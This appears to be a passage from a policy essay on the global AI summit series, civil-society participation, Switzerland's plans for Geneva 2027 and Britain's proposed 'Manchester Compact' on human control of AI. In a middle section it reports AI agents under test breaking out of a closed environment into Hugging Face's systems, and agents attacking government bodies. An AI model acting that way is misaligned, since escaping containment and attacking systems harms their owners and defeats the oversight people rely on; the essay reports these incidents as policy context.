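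The attention did not carry over into what governments signed, either. The Bletchley Declaration, which the critics thought inadequate, has more about fairness and human rights than the New Delhi text. Judging by the record so far, civil society groups have little reason to attend a summit if their purpose is to change the declaration. Attending is still worthwhile for reaching journalists, meeting allies and embarrassing a host, provided someone else pays for the travel. Deshmukh and colleagues chose to engage on their own terms, with a series of publications intended to give "impact" a different meaning.

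Much of the discussion of harm had meanwhile moved to side events, which Alanoca and Okolo observed had become more formal as the summits' official agendas narrowed. In New Delhi these included a symposium on participatory AI co-chaired by Kapoor and Davies, a colloquium for researchers from the Global South, and AI Safety Connect, a gathering on the safety of advanced AI. Safety specialists had been inside Bletchley Park in 2023 while many of their critics were outside, but by 2026 both groups were on the margins of a summit that had become a trade fair.

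### The "remote" risks, three years on

The signatories of the open letter had called the risks on Britain's agenda remote. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested in a closed environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Daniel Stauffacher, founder of the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, opened a newspaper article with the break-in, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, noted that by October there were also reports of agents from American laboratories behaving unpredictably and attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

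The break-in was a small-scale case of loss of control as British officials had defined it, and it happened less than three years after Bletchley Park. Although it was nowhere near a catastrophe, "remote" now looks like a poor description of the risk, and the French organisers' phrase, "science fiction", looks even less accurate.

The existing harms that concerned the critics have also become more pressing. In the United States, OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging harm to people who used ChatGPT. Breese also counted widespread damage to mental health among the harms AI had already caused, citing research that associated daily AI use with symptoms of depression. That association does not prove that one caused the other.

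Both cases involve general-purpose models from one of the companies Sunak invited. They undermine the 2023 plan to discuss such models at a summit and leave most of their social effects to other bodies, because the same product can raise both kinds of problem in the same year. How a government should divide its effort between them remains an open question. The lawsuits concern people who may already have been badly hurt, while the break-in matters mainly as a warning about what more capable agents could do.

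### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin offered to host it, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Swissinfo. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

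That brings back the word "safe", but "safe use" could cover a frontier model or a chatbot in a school, so the phrase does not show whether extreme risks will be on the programme. Swiss officials say they have kept the framework open enough to respond to new developments. In August they chose Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory until 2025, to lead the preparations.

It is also unclear how prominent human rights will be. In November 2025, Switzerland planned to make human and fundamental rights one focus of the summit, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). The Swiss Federal Council's announcement the following August, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), does not mention them.

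This may only be because the press release was brief. In July the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, had told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that AI must be firmly anchored in human rights, and had warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that Switzerland was chairing, so his words do not commit the summit to anything.

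Rösti also wanted decisions about AI to come from a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The Swiss have started consulting earlier than the British did. On 1 April, officials helped to lead an invitation-only round table in Zurich with people from government, universities, industry and civil society. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) presents the findings. A series of consultations called Road to Geneva, open to civil society, will run until the summit. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political results.

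Campaigners have told the Swiss what they want. On 6 May the Federal Office of Communications co-hosted an online workshop for more than 65 people from five regions, which Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes. Participants in every regional group put human rights first. They wanted the summit to deal with near-term harms, such as biometric surveillance and data taken from communities without consent, in addition to frontier risks. They also asked for:

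- money for travel and help with visas, without which many groups from poorer countries could not come;
- a formal part in setting the agenda, with an account of how officials had used each contribution;
- a public register of promises, with a named owner and a deadline for each.

The register would fill a gap that Hickok and colleagues pointed out. The summits have no secretariat and no agreed way of choosing hosts, and nobody checks at each summit whether governments and companies have kept the promises they made at the previous one. Campaigners have to start again with each new host, often at short notice.

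Swiss officials told the workshop that they would involve the international organisations based in Geneva, and named the International Labour Organization, which was conspicuously absent from the 2023 guest list. Unions sit on its governing bodies alongside governments and employers, so inviting it would be a simple way to bring workers into the discussion. Officials have not said what role it would play.

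People worried about extreme risks are lobbying too. Stauffacher, whose foundation co-hosted the April round table, has argued in the Swiss press and at a conference in China that the Geneva summit should address these risks, according to ICT4Peace.

The official meeting will again have side events. They include the participatory AI symposium and AI for Good, an annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Alanoca and Okolo were wary of AI for Good, writing that almost half its speakers in 2025 came from technology companies and that the organisers had censored Abeba Birhane, a researcher who had spoken at the AI and Society Forum in London in 2023. They asked the Swiss to include civil-society groups in designing the agenda and to help with costs in one of the world's most expensive cities.

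### Britain returns to human control

Britain is again focusing on the danger it helped put on the international agenda in 2023, this time through the G20. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. At his party's conference that autumn, he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the group to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a global code, Breese reported.

More than 70 MPs and peers wanted much more, and in September they asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass human abilities. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then argued that Britain had in effect banned it already, because the country lacked the necessary data centres and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language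 model there. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that copied protected work without a licence would risk a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban.

Breese described British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. Another of her examples of harm was a false intelligence report produced with AI that could have led to fighting. By the end of November the prime minister had put his weight on the first side. He told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that humans must always stay in control of AI, and proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will adopt. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four principles:

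- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's immediate reason was a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute told him that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with founding the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI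 debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The institute has more information than was available in 2023, when Sunak had to rely largely on what developers told him. Earlier in 2026 it was the only organisation outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). But it stopped working on bias in 2025, so a prime minister who takes its advice on AI will hear much more about control and cyberattacks than about discrimination.

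Burnham was also concerned about misuse. He said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' computers suggested the use of AI tools, though the investigation was not over. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Two of his principles, openness from developers and independent checks, resemble what the civil-society guests at Bletchley Park had asked for. But his approach to drawing them up was closer to Sunak's. He consulted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the days beforehand and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. His office's announcement gives roles to governments, companies and independent experts, but not to unions or rights groups.

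It also does not mention Geneva. Britain will seek an agreement on frontier AI through the G20 in the same year that Switzerland holds its summit, and Swiss officials have said they want to avoid duplicating other forums. They could leave the question of how to control advanced AI to the G20, much as Britain in 2023 left discrimination to the bodies already discussing it.
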